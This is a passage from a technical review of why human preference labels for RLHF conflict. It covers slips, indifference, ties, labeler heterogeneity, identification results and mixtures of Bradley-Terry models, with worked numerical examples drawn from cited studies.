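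Two responses can receive similar rewards without being interchangeable. Liu, Ge and Zhu give examples of pairs that ten reward models scored almost equally on average. In one, a user wants a running routine, and both responses ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. A tie seems natural here. In another, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists several interpretations, while the other concentrates on poverty and homelessness and then digresses to parents' hopes for their children. These answers are so different that labelers might well have preferences between them, even if those preferences cancel out on average.

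### How often do labelers report ties?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people answered "about the same" in 18.0% of judgments. A single θ for all pairs would have to be at least 1.44 to produce that many ties.

The tie rate depended on which model wrote the responses. Under the study's ordinary instructions for using personal information, people reported ties on 21.1% of pairs from GPT-5.2, 15.4% from Claude Opus 5 and 9.8% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers assigned the models at random, so these differences probably come more from the responses than from the judges' habits.

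The overall rate may be low for RLHF, because the researchers selected pairs with substantial differences. The five-step scale also let people record a slight preference, which may have drawn some answers away from the middle. And "about the same" could mean that someone was indifferent, undecided or uninterested.

*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) found a similar rate with gift cards at stake. In the study, 138 people chose as many items as they liked from sets of two to four. Each item was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. Anyone who chose everything in a set might receive any item from it, so they had a reason to leave out items they liked less. People chose both items in 16% of the two-item sets.

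### What reading behaviour can reveal

The way labelers read might show when they are unsure, even without a tie option. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected three labels for each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses. They kept the text blurry until a labeler moved the mouse over it, so they could record what each of the 300 labelers read and in what order.

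Labelers went back and forth between the responses in 17.7% of judgments. Labelers who disagreed with each other did this more often (p = 0.002). They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and moved between sections of the page slightly more often. We would expect these differences if some disagreements come from close or difficult choices.

However, returning to any part of the text was more common among labelers who agreed (p = 0.001). Labelers most often returned to the response they went on to choose, perhaps to check it before answering, so those who look twice may be careful rather than undecided.

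The average differences are too small to classify individual labels. They also don't distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, since either could make someone hesitate. De Langis and colleagues also found that labelers often skipped the ends of responses, especially those they rejected. Some labels may therefore reflect a preference between the openings of responses rather than the full texts.

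### Does a tie option invite low effort?

A labeler who earns a fixed amount per comparison could click "about the same" without reading either response. Survey research gives some reason to worry about this. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) reports nine experiments on a related option. "No opinion" options appealed most to people with less education and people who put little effort into answering, and people chose them more often towards the end of a survey. Removing the options did not make answers less consistent over time.

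The choice experiments are more encouraging. In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, participants took longest when they said they could not rank two gambles. In Gerasimou's experiment, people spent an average of 7.6 seconds when they chose both items and 5.8 seconds when they chose one, though the extra click accounts for some of the difference. Only three of the original 141 participants chose everything every time, and Gerasimou excluded them from the analysis.

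These participants had more reason to answer carefully than most labelers do, because their answers affected what they received and Gerasimou did not let anyone leave for the first 50 minutes. The results show that people can use such options thoughtfully, but labelers paid by the item may not.

When the tie option is removed, careless labelers who would have chosen it without reading the responses vote arbitrarily instead, and arbitrary votes are harder to recognise than careless ties. The stronger argument for forced choice is that it may draw out weak preferences that people would otherwise not report. Suppose 60 labelers slightly prefer A and 40 slightly prefer B. If half of each group report a tie, the remaining votes still favour A by three to two, but there are only 50 of them. If A's supporters are more likely to report ties, B can win. For example, if 40 of A's supporters and 10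 of B's report ties, B wins by 30 votes to 20.

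## When do conflicting labels reflect people who want different things?

Annotators who prefer short answers will disagree with those who prefer long ones, even when both label carefully. One annotator's preferences can also change from day to day. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, as opposed to mistakes caused by inattention. The paper describes telling the two apart as an open challenge.

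If labelers want different things, they should still disagree when they answer the same question again. Each labeler's choices should also follow a pattern across prompts, so that someone who picks the shorter response to one prompt tends to pick the shorter response to others. Knowing who a labeler is, or what they chose before, should then help predict their next choice.

### Patterns across items and people

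Instead of asking the same question twice, researchers can give each person two different prompts, each with a brief and a detailed response, so that people can't repeat a remembered answer. If mistakes cause the split in the votes, many people will choose the brief response once and the detailed one once. If people firmly prefer brevity or detail, most will choose the same kind both times. Researchers still need to shuffle the order of the responses, because someone who always clicks on the left will appear to prefer brevity if the brief response is always there.

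Changes in what one person wants are harder to detect, because a changed answer to a repeated question can look like a mistake. The best clue is that several answers change together, as they did for the people in Birnbaum and Bahra's experiment who reversed all 20 answers between two blocks.

Researchers sometimes cite a weaker sign that people want different things, which is disagreement that persists as they collect more ratings. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) mentions earlier work that found such disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another. A lasting split doesn't show that anyone has a firm view, because the votes would also stay split if everyone tossed a coin.

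Labelers can also differ in lasting ways unrelated to what they want. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied how 1,394 PRISM users scored responses from 0 to 100. When Raj converted a reward model's rewards into predicted scores the same way for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points. Adjusting the conversion to each person's earlier scores reduced the error to 23.3 points. Most of this improvement came from knowing whether someone generally gives high or low scores.

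A person who scores two responses 30 and 50 ranks them in the same order as someone who scores them 60 and 80. The model therefore correctly predicted which response a person would prefer equally often with and without Raj's adjustment (68.3% of the time).

Demographics barely predicted how people used the scale. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining link was between gender and how high people's scores were overall, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. A developer who looks only at demographic groups could easily miss lasting differences between people, though demographics may still be related to preferences.

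### Contested pairs in two preference datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of disagreement about AI responses. The researchers obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and they could report a tie or say whether their preference was slight or strong. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of each response in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one.

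Zhang and colleagues called a pair of responses contested if labelers disagreed about which was better and at least one preference was strong. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some labelers strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and looked for reasons why people might disagree. They settled on ten causes, and a pair could have more than one:

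| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request is unclear, and the responses interpret it differently | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
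| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, but in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Another user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One model described itself as a database server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions.

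Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements aren't simple noise.

### Would the same labelers disagree again?

The data are not enough to support that conclusion. Nobody asked the labelers to judge the pairs again, so we don't know whether the person who chose the 53-word answer about necklaces would choose it a second time. They might always prefer short answers, or they might have been in a hurry or had no preference.

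Slips alone can produce many contested pairs. If four labelers all prefer the same response and each slips 10% of the time, they will disagree on 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). Three labelers will disagree on 27%. A 10% slip rate is within the 4% to 13% range that Birnbaum estimated for choices between gambles. The real datasets are more complicated because labelers could give ties and the researchers required a strong preference, but noise could still explain figures as high as 39% and 24%. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain this way, because a slip would have to turn a clear preference into its opposite.

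The list of causes also doesn't show whether the labelers wanted different things. It has no category for a labeler's mistake or an arbitrary choice. The "errors" category refers to mistakes in the responses, which some labelers may overlook or mind less than others. And since almost any two responses differ in length or format, a reader can nearly always find a plausible reason for a disagreement. To test whether these differences explain the disagreements, the researchers could mix in pairs on which the labelers had agreed, hide the votes, and see whether they find the same differences just as often.

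Three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6. Their agreement was higher than that of the experts in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues. But coders can agree that two responses differ in length without knowing whether anyone voted because of length.

The existing votes could provide a better test. MultiPref's 189 labelers judged about 225 pairs each on average, so researchers could check whether people who chose the shorter response to some prompts also did so for others. If a labeler chose at random, the share of shorter responses chosen over 225 pairs would have a standard deviation of only 3.3 percentage points, so a consistent preference for brevity should be detectable. Researchers would need to compare each labeler's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs, since the shorter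 response is sometimes better.

### Can a reward model predict disagreement?

Developers may want to know when people are likely to disagree, whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They expected a good model to give similar rewards to two responses when people disagreed strongly, and very different rewards when people agreed.

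They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a model gives a randomly drawn contested pair a smaller reward difference than a randomly drawn agreed pair. Random guessing would score 0.5. The standard Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, and two larger reward models from other developers scored 0.40 and 0.49.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't make this failure inevitable, because a model trained on every vote should learn a small reward difference for a pair that splits people evenly. But for a new pair, the model has to predict the split from the text alone, and the standard models couldn't.

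Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to predict a whole distribution of rewards for each response, with an average and a standard deviation. The difference between two rewards then also has a distribution. The model predicts a tie when the difference is less than 0.5, a slight preference when it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a strong preference when it is larger. Suppose A's average reward is 0.5 higher than B's:

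| Standard deviation of the difference | Strongly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Strongly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 34% | 34% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |

Both rows have the same average difference, but the second predicts strong preferences on both sides. Training adjusted the model's averages and standard deviations until the predicted shares were close to the actual votes.

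This model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which response people preferred about as well as the standard models did. Another model, which predicted how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

These are improvements, but even the best model would pick out the contested pair only about two times in three. The scores are also imprecise. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref test pairs were strongly contested, that is only about 55 pairs, so each score is uncertain by nearly 0.1 either way. And careless voting would also widen the distribution, so we can't tell from a wide distribution why people disagree.

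AI models that act as judges have a similar problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs, almost the same as the 73.1% for pairs people agreed on. When people disagreed about whether the model should have complied or refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### Splitting disagreement into its sources

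With repeated judgments, researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the items and how much from the people. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from a simple model in which a labeler's tendency to give the correct label depends on:

the item's difficulty + the labeler's lasting tendencies + momentary noise

For subjective questions, some researchers allow each labeler to have their own correct answer. One person might always call the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does, and both would be correct by their own standards.

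Chew and colleagues applied this idea to a dataset in which four people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. They labeled 500 items and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The researchers modeled the log odds that a reviewer would accept an answer as:

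baseline + labeler + reviewer + item + labeler–reviewer pair

The last term is positive if a reviewer accepts a particular labeler's answers more often than the other terms predict. The researchers also modeled two kinds of error, namely departing from the group's consensus and later rejecting one's own answer. The table shows how much each source varied, as a variance in log odds:

| Outcome | Items | Labelers | Reviewers | Rounds | Labeler–reviewer pairs |
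|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label departs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | – | 0.05 | – |
| Labeler later rejects their own answer | 0.00 | 1.41 | – | – | – |
| Reviewer accepts an answer | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.16 | – | 0.23 |

In the last row, the baseline is a 90% chance that a typical reviewer accepts a typical answer. The chance falls to 77% for a reviewer one standard deviation stricter and rises to 97% for one who is one standard deviation more lenient. The match between labeler and reviewer has a smaller effect. A one-standard-deviation change in it moves the 90% to 86% or 94%. These figures leave out the randomness of each decision, which accounts for more than half the total variance on this scale.

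Chew and colleagues conclude that lasting differences between people describe this task better than a single correct answer does, but the evidence is mixed. They had said that such differences should make the labeler and pair variances much larger than the item variance, but the item variance is about four times the pair variance. Only the reviewer variance is larger than the item variance, and it reflects how strict reviewers are, not what they think the right answer is. Likewise, the 1.41 in the second row shows that some people rejected their own answers more often than others did, which is a difference in consistency or in strictness towards oneself.

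The estimates also come from only four people. Even if we knew each person's strictness exactly, a variance estimated from four people would have a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. In four of the 16 labeler–reviewer pairs, the labeler and reviewer are the same person, so part of the pair variance may come from people approving their own reasoning. Chew and colleagues add that two people can agree consistently because they learned the same shortcut or have the same expertise.

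The high acceptance rate may be the most informative result. The four people originally labeled many items differently, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.31 to 0.41 between any two of them. Yet a typical reviewer accepted about 90% of answers, which must have included many labels that differed from their own. Much of the disagreement was therefore between answers that the same person could find reasonable, rather than between people with firmly opposed views.

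#### Recognising a labeler from their answers

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used the same dataset to test whether each person's answers follow a pattern across items. They trained a classifier to identify which of the four people wrote an answer. To stop it from relying on an item's subject, they turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers and removed the part that resembled the original sentences.

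The classifier named the right person from a single answer 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers averaged 50 answers by the same person, the classifier was right 96.4% of the time. Averaging tends to cancel out the quirks of single items but preserves the person's habits.

It is easier to tell two labelers with different preferences apart when you have more votes from each. Suppose one labeler chooses the shorter response 60% of the time and another chooses it 40% of the time. From a single vote, you would guess correctly which of them cast it 60% of the time. From 50 votes by the same person, you would guess correctly about 92% of the time.

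The classifier recognised people partly by their writing style, such as the length of their explanations. Simple features like this identified the writer of a single answer 50.2% of the time. But Chen and colleagues could still identify people almost perfectly from grouped answers after removing what those features predicted. They also found recurring ways of interpreting the task in each person's answers, such as checking whether the text supports every detail. RLHF labels usually come without explanations, so recognising a labeler would take many more labels.

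### Fitting a mixture of Bradley-Terry models

If labelers fall into groups with different preferences, a developer can estimate a separate set of rewards for each group without knowing who belongs to it. In a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each labeler has a hidden type, and each type has its own rewards and its own share of the population. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, give a formal definition for rankings of any length, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-option case. With two types, the probability of everything a labeler chose is:

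share of type 1 × P(choices if type 1) + share of type 2 × P(choices if type 2)

We need the rewards to work out which type each labeler belongs to, but we need to know the labelers' types to estimate the rewards. Expectation-maximization handles this by starting with a guess about the shares and rewards. It then calculates how likely each labeler is to belong to each type, and re-estimates the shares and rewards using those probabilities as weights. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

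Suppose four labelers each compare a brief response with a detailed one for five prompts. Ann chooses the brief response five times, Ben and Cal choose it four times each, and Dee chooses it once. The brief response gets 14 of 20 votes, and a single reward model would learn only this overall rate of 70%. For simplicity, assume that each type of labeler has the same reward difference between brief and detailed responses for every prompt.

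We start by guessing that the types are equally common, and that type 1 chooses the brief response 60% of the time and type 2 chooses it 40% of the time. The probability that Ann is type 1 is then:

0.5 × 0.6⁵ / (0.5 × 0.6⁵ + 0.5 × 0.4⁵) = 88%

The same calculation gives 77% for Ben and Cal and 23% for Dee. The new share of type 1 is the average of these probabilities, 66%. To update its preferences, we count 88% of each of Ann's votes, 77% of each of Ben's and Cal's, and 23% of each of Dee's. In this weighted count, the brief response gets 81% of type 1's votes. Repeating the steps gives:

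| Round | Share of type 1 | Type 1 chooses brief | Type 2 chooses brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 66% | 81% | 47% |
| 2 | 68% | 86% | 35% |
| 3 | 72% | 87% | 27% |
| Final | 75% | 86% | 21% |

The final reward for brief responses is about 1.9 higher than for detailed ones for type 1, and about 1.3 lower for type 2. Ann, Ben and Cal almost certainly belong to type 1 and Dee to type 2. The model treats the occasional votes against a type's preference, such as Dee's one vote for a brief response, as noise.

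This result doesn't prove that there are two types, because the algorithm always finds as many as the developer asks for. The votes are about five times as probable with two types as with one, but the second type adds two parameters to the model. Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, requires two extra parameters to make the votes more than seven times as probable. With only 20 votes, the rule therefore favors a single type.

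A fitted type may not represent a preference. If some labelers choose at random, the algorithm can put them in a group whose rewards are nearly equal for every option. The model also gives each labeler a single type, so it can't represent someone whose wishes change from day to day. A developer could allow for this by assigning a type to each working session instead of each labeler.

#### Mixtures for language models

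In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use the same alternating steps to train a separate language model for each type, without fitting reward models first. They assume that the prompts a labeler sees don't depend on the labeler's type. This assumption is reasonable if a company assigns prompts at random, but less so if users write their own, as in PRISM. The method also needs more than one vote from each labeler, because one choice between two responses per labeler isn't enough to identify the types.

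Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a simpler version that assigns each labeler entirely to the most likely type instead of splitting their votes. In the example above, this would put Ann, Ben and Cal in one group and Dee in the other after the first round. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on 60 labelers, simulated by instructing GPT-4 to have one of two sets of preferences. After four rounds, it had sorted them all correctly. This shows that the method can find clear groups when they exist and the developer knows how many there are, but real people may not fall into such groups.

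### Different values or different readings?

Two labelers who consistently disagree may still want the same things. For example, one may read "helpful" as "ready to use" and the other as "informative", and each may apply their own reading without a mistake. A mixture model would still put them in different types.

Further questions can help to tell these cases apart. Take the earlier example of the burned-out user, where A is a message ready to send and B explains the options. Whenever we ask which is more helpful, Ann says A and Dee says B. The other answers could look like this:

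| Question | If they read "helpful" differently | If they value different things |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | Ann: A, Dee: B | Ann: A, Dee: B |
| Which is quicker to use? | Both: A | Both: A |
| Which explains the options better? | Both: B | Both: B |
| Which would you rather receive? | Both: A | Ann: A, Dee: B |

In the first case, clearer instructions would remove the disagreement. In the second, Ann and Dee agree about what each response does but want different responses. If the instructions said to choose the more informative response, both would pick B, but Ann would still rather receive A. So agreement under stricter instructions doesn't prove that people want the same thing.

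The user's request can also be ambiguous, as in the database server example. Two labelers may have the same idea of helpfulness but interpret the request differently.

People can also agree about what a word means but set different thresholds for applying it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that people had labeled as hateful or merely offensive. The labelers also highlighted the words that justified their choice, and some pairs highlighted the same words but chose different labels. That makes misreading less likely and suggests that they had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. However, a labeler with no settled threshold could also highlight an insult and then choose either label.

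Different thresholds often don't matter when people compare two responses. Ann may call many more remarks offensive than Dee, yet they may always agree on which of two remarks is worse. But thresholds can matter when one response complies with a risky request and the other refuses. If Ann thinks the risk justifies a refusal and Dee doesn't, they will choose different responses even if they agree on how risky the request is.

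## Can ordinary RLHF labels show which cause is at work?

In the simplest RLHF dataset, each labeler compares a pair of responses once, has to pick a winner, and stays anonymous, so nobody can tell which labels came from the same person. Developers can't find out from this data why people disagreed about a pair, because even unlimited labels would show only how often people choose each response.

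Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. When it isn't, more labels of the same kind won't help, so developers need a different kind of data or extra assumptions.

### What one anonymous label reveals

Saravanan and colleagues describe each labeler's view of two responses, A and B, with two numbers. The first is the chance that the labeler has no preference to report when asked, perhaps because the responses seem equal or impossible to compare. The second, which we will call the labeler's lean, is the chance that they report preferring A minus the chance that they report preferring B. It ranges from 1 for someone who always reports preferring A to −1 for someone who always reports preferring B.

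Three quantities then describe the whole population:

- μ, the overall preference, is the average lean.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean across people.
- α, the non-binary share, is the average chance of having no preference to report.

If people with no preference toss a fair coin, A's share of the forced choices is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. A 70% vote for A means that μ is 0.4, but the other two quantities can take any values within these limits:

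α ≤ 1 − |μ| = 0.6

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² = 0.84 − α

The first limit holds because A leads by 40 points, so at least 40% of answers must reflect a preference. The second holds because people who often have no preference can't lean strongly either way, which limits how far apart their leans can be. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within the limits could produce the same vote.

The table shows the three stories from the start, along with the population in which all three causes operate together:

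| Population | τ | α | Reversals when asked again | Ties if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: all prefer A, 30% slips | 0 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| Indifference: 40% prefer A, 60% toss a coin | 0.24 | 0.6 | 30% | 60% |
| Hidden heterogeneity: 70% prefer A, 30% prefer B | 0.84 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All three: 65% prefer A, 15% prefer B, 20% toss a coin, 10% slips | 0.35 | 0.2 | 24% | 20% |

In the second row, τ is above zero although nobody prefers B, because some people prefer A and others have no preference. A positive τ therefore doesn't prove that people have opposite preferences.

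Anonymous forced choices look the same in all four populations, so any method that uses only these choices to decide between two of the populations must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

It is optimistic to assume that people with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 10 people prefer A, 30 prefer B, and the other 60 have no preference but all pick A because it is longer. A wins by 70 to 30, although people with a preference favour B by three to one. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if nobody knows how people choose when they have no preference, the vote doesn't even identify μ. Shuffling the order of the responses removes a bias towards the left or right, but not a bias towards length.

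### What a second answer adds

If the same people answer again, their reversals identify τ:

τ = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers)

With a 70–30 split, two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). In the noise scenario, people also disagree with themselves 42% of the time, so τ is zero. In the indifference scenario, they disagree with themselves 30% of the time, which is 12 points lower, and τ is 0.24. When everyone has a firm preference, nobody reverses, and τ is 0.84.

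The formula also applies to the experiment in which Abercrombie and colleagues repeated questions after two weeks. When judging whether texts were offensive, pairs of people disagreed on 31.7% of items, and individuals changed their own answers on 25.6%. The formula gives an average τ of about 0.12. If nobody had changed an answer, τ would have been 0.63, so lasting differences between people account for only about a fifth of the variation in labels for the same text.

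These calculations assume that people answer independently each time, given their lasting views. Remembering an earlier answer can break this assumption. If people in the noise story copied their first answer 30% of the time, reversals would fall from 42% to 29%, almost the same rate as in the indifference story.

Changes of mind cause the opposite problem. Suppose everyone truly prefers A on 70% of days and B on the other 30%, and never slips. When asked again on another day, they will reverse 42% of their answers, just as they would if the cause were noise, and τ will be zero. Repeating a single question can therefore reveal lasting differences between people, but it can't distinguish one person's changing preferences from noise.

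### Why repeats and ties work better together

A 70% vote for A and a 30% reversal rate are also compatible with any α from 0 to 0.6. The indifference story is at the upper end of this range. At the lower end is the population that the true and error model would infer from the same answers, in which 81.6% prefer A, 18.4% prefer B and everyone slips 18.4% of the time. A third answer can separate the two:

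| Three answers | 40% prefer A, 60% toss a coin | 81.6% prefer A, 18.4% prefer B, 18.4% slips |
|---|---|---|
| A every time | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| A twice, B once | 22.5% | 31.5% |
| A once, B twice | 22.5% | 13.5% |
| B every time | 7.5% | 10.5% |

The two populations differ most clearly among the 45% of people who give mixed answers. Coin-tossers are equally likely to choose mostly A or mostly B, but in the other population, 70% of people with mixed answers choose mostly A. With 100 labelers answering three times each, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this difference about five times in six. However, careless labelers could produce the same pattern as indifferent ones.

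A tie option separates these two populations with far fewer answers. If people use it honestly, 60% of the first population will report a tie and nobody in the second will. Ten labelers answering once each would almost certainly be enough, since the chance that none of ten people from the first population reports a tie is about 1 in 10,000.

But a tie option alone can't distinguish noise from hidden heterogeneity. In either case, people would still give 70 votes to A, 30 to B and no ties. Saravanan and colleagues prove that developers need both repeats and a tie option to identify μ, τ and α.

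Researchers can learn even more by offering the tie option both times. Suppose 60% of answers are ties. If the same 60% of people never have a preference, 60% will report a tie twice. If everyone instead lacks a preference on a random 60% of occasions, only 36% will.

Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would also identify the size of each group, provided that labelers understand the difference.

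### Denoise, personalize or ask again?

Saravanan and colleagues use these measurements to decide how to handle a disagreement. If α is above 0.15, the developer should ask for richer feedback or not choose a winner ("query"). Otherwise, the developer should personalize if τ is above 0.15, and treat the disagreement as noise if τ is not ("denoise"). A large α takes priority because they consider it safer to ask more questions before averaging votes or building separate models.

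They tested the rule on 360 simulated comparisons, 120 of each kind:

| Correct action | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalize | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Query | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Each group had the same range of vote shares, so the votes did not indicate the right action. Every comparison had 512 anonymous labels, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and the same number of labels with a tie option.

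With anonymous labels alone, a developer could only guess, and would be right a third of the time. Adding repeats revealed which comparisons needed personalization, but not which needed more questions. Adding only the tie option had the opposite result. The rule needed both additions to recover all three actions.

With small samples, sampling error would still cause the rule to make many mistakes. For a 70–30 vote and 16 repeated pairs, it would recommend personalization for about 30% of the comparisons where the disagreement is noise and miss about 18% of those that need personalization. With 64 repeated pairs, these rates fall to about 17% and 2%.

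The mathematical guarantee requires much more data. Under the published bounds, we can be 95% sure of making no mistake on any of the 360 comparisons if each has about 81,000 anonymous labels, 20,000 repeated pairs and 1,300 labels with a tie option. These bounds are cautious, and fewer labels would probably be enough, but they show how hard it is to diagnose comparisons one at a time.

The task was also easier in the simulation than it would be in practice, because every comparison had one clear problem and the simulated people met all the assumptions. In the population with all three causes, α is 0.2, so the rule recommends asking more questions. That may be sensible, but no one could infer from it that 15% of people prefer B or that the slip rate is 10%.

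Nor can τ separate different wishes from different readings of a word like "helpful".

### How much do rewards vary between people?

A developer may want to know how strongly people prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) assumes that each type of person has their own rewards and that the goal is to find the responses with the highest average reward. It proves that anonymous comparisons can't reveal how responses rank by this average.

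If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% vote for A could mean that everyone has a reward difference of 0.85 in A's favour. It could also mean that three quarters of people have a difference of 2.64 in A's favour and the rest have a difference of 10 in B's favour. In the second case, the average difference is 0.75 × 2.64 − 0.25 × 10 = −0.52, so B has the higher average reward.

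If the minority's difference were 5 instead of 10, A would have the higher average. People with a difference of 5 pick B 99.3% of the time, and those with a difference of 10 do so 99.995% of the time. A developer would need hundreds of answers from this minority alone to tell which difference is correct.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that standard estimation methods can't use anonymous labels to work out how much reward differences vary between people. With two labels from each person, however, the variance can be approximated:

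variance of reward differences ≈ [P(A both times) − P(A)²] / slope²

The slope is how quickly the choice probability changes with the reward difference, measured at the average difference. The numerator is exactly τ/4, so this method uses the same information as the repeats discussed above.

Suppose A gets 70% of the votes and 55% of people choose it twice. The numerator is 0.55 − 0.7² = 0.06. The slope is about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the variance is about 0.06 / 0.21² ≈ 1.4 and the standard deviation is about 1.2.

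The approximation works best when people's rewards are similar. In the hidden heterogeneity case, where nobody makes labeling mistakes, it gives a standard deviation of about 2.2. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who always chooses the same response has an infinite reward difference.

A person's two labels don't have to answer the same question. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how one person will choose in any two comparisons, then apply it to the case where both comparisons are the same. This avoids the problem of people remembering their earlier answers. But the model has to predict accurately when the two comparisons are identical, and its training data may not include such cases.

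In a small simulation with three types of people, standard direct preference optimization favoured a compromise between the responses each type liked best, although other responses had a higher average reward. Correcting the method with the estimated variance made it favour the responses with the highest average reward.

### When can developers recover hidden groups?

The results for a single comparison assume nothing about how people's choices between different responses are related. If developers assume each group follows a Bradley-Terry model, even anonymous labels can provide some evidence of the groups.

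Suppose 70% of labelers give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 30% give them 0, 1 and 2. A then beats B 59.2% of the time, B beats C just as often, and A beats C 65.2% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two rates predicts 67.9% for the third. The gap is a sign that one set of rewards doesn't fit everyone.

But a developer would need about 7,000 labels for each of the three comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. Even then, the cause would be uncertain, because a single Bradley-Terry model can fail for other reasons, such as some responses being easier to compare than others.

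To recover the groups themselves, developers need more than three responses. Two groups have 2n − 1 unknowns for n responses: n − 1 reward differences for each group, plus the size of one group. The number of different pairs is n(n − 1)/2:

| Responses | Choice rates | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

With fewer than five responses, there are fewer preference rates than unknowns. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that five or more responses are enough to identify two groups, except in rare special cases. In one such case, two equally large groups have exactly opposite rewards, so every vote splits 50–50 and nobody can tell how strong their preferences are or whether they have any.

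The proof assumes exact choice rates for every pair, exactly two groups, and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't show how many labels a real project would need. A dataset with only two responses per prompt provides one choice rate per prompt, so developers would have to make further assumptions about how a group's preferences carry over from one prompt to another.

#### Why rankings help

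A ranking of several responses gives multiple comparisons from the same person. Suppose half the labelers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone ranked at random. But only two of the six possible orders appear in the complete rankings, which would be very unlikely in a large sample of random rankings.

The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry by assuming that people choose the best response first, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Zhang and colleagues prove that two Plackett-Luce groups are identifiable from rankings of four or more responses, with rare exceptions. The same is true if people choose only the best response from each set of three, as long as there are at least four responses in total.

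Pairwise preferences can sometimes identify different types of annotators. Two groups that each follow a Bradley-Terry model can be identifiable from pairwise choices between five responses, and labels that share an annotator ID contain more information than anonymous ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that developers can't identify annotator types from pairwise preferences and need rankings of three or more responses, which is too strong as a general rule.

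Developers who split each ranking into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, lose the advantage of rankings unless they record which pairs came from the same person. Even a complete ranking reflects a person's preferences on only one occasion, so it can't show whether rankings differ because people differ or because their preferences change over time.

#### When noise hides the groups

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, study mixtures of Bradley-Terry models in which some share of each group's choices are fair coin tosses and the rest follow the group's rewards. They test whether their method can recover known groups from data generated from those groups.

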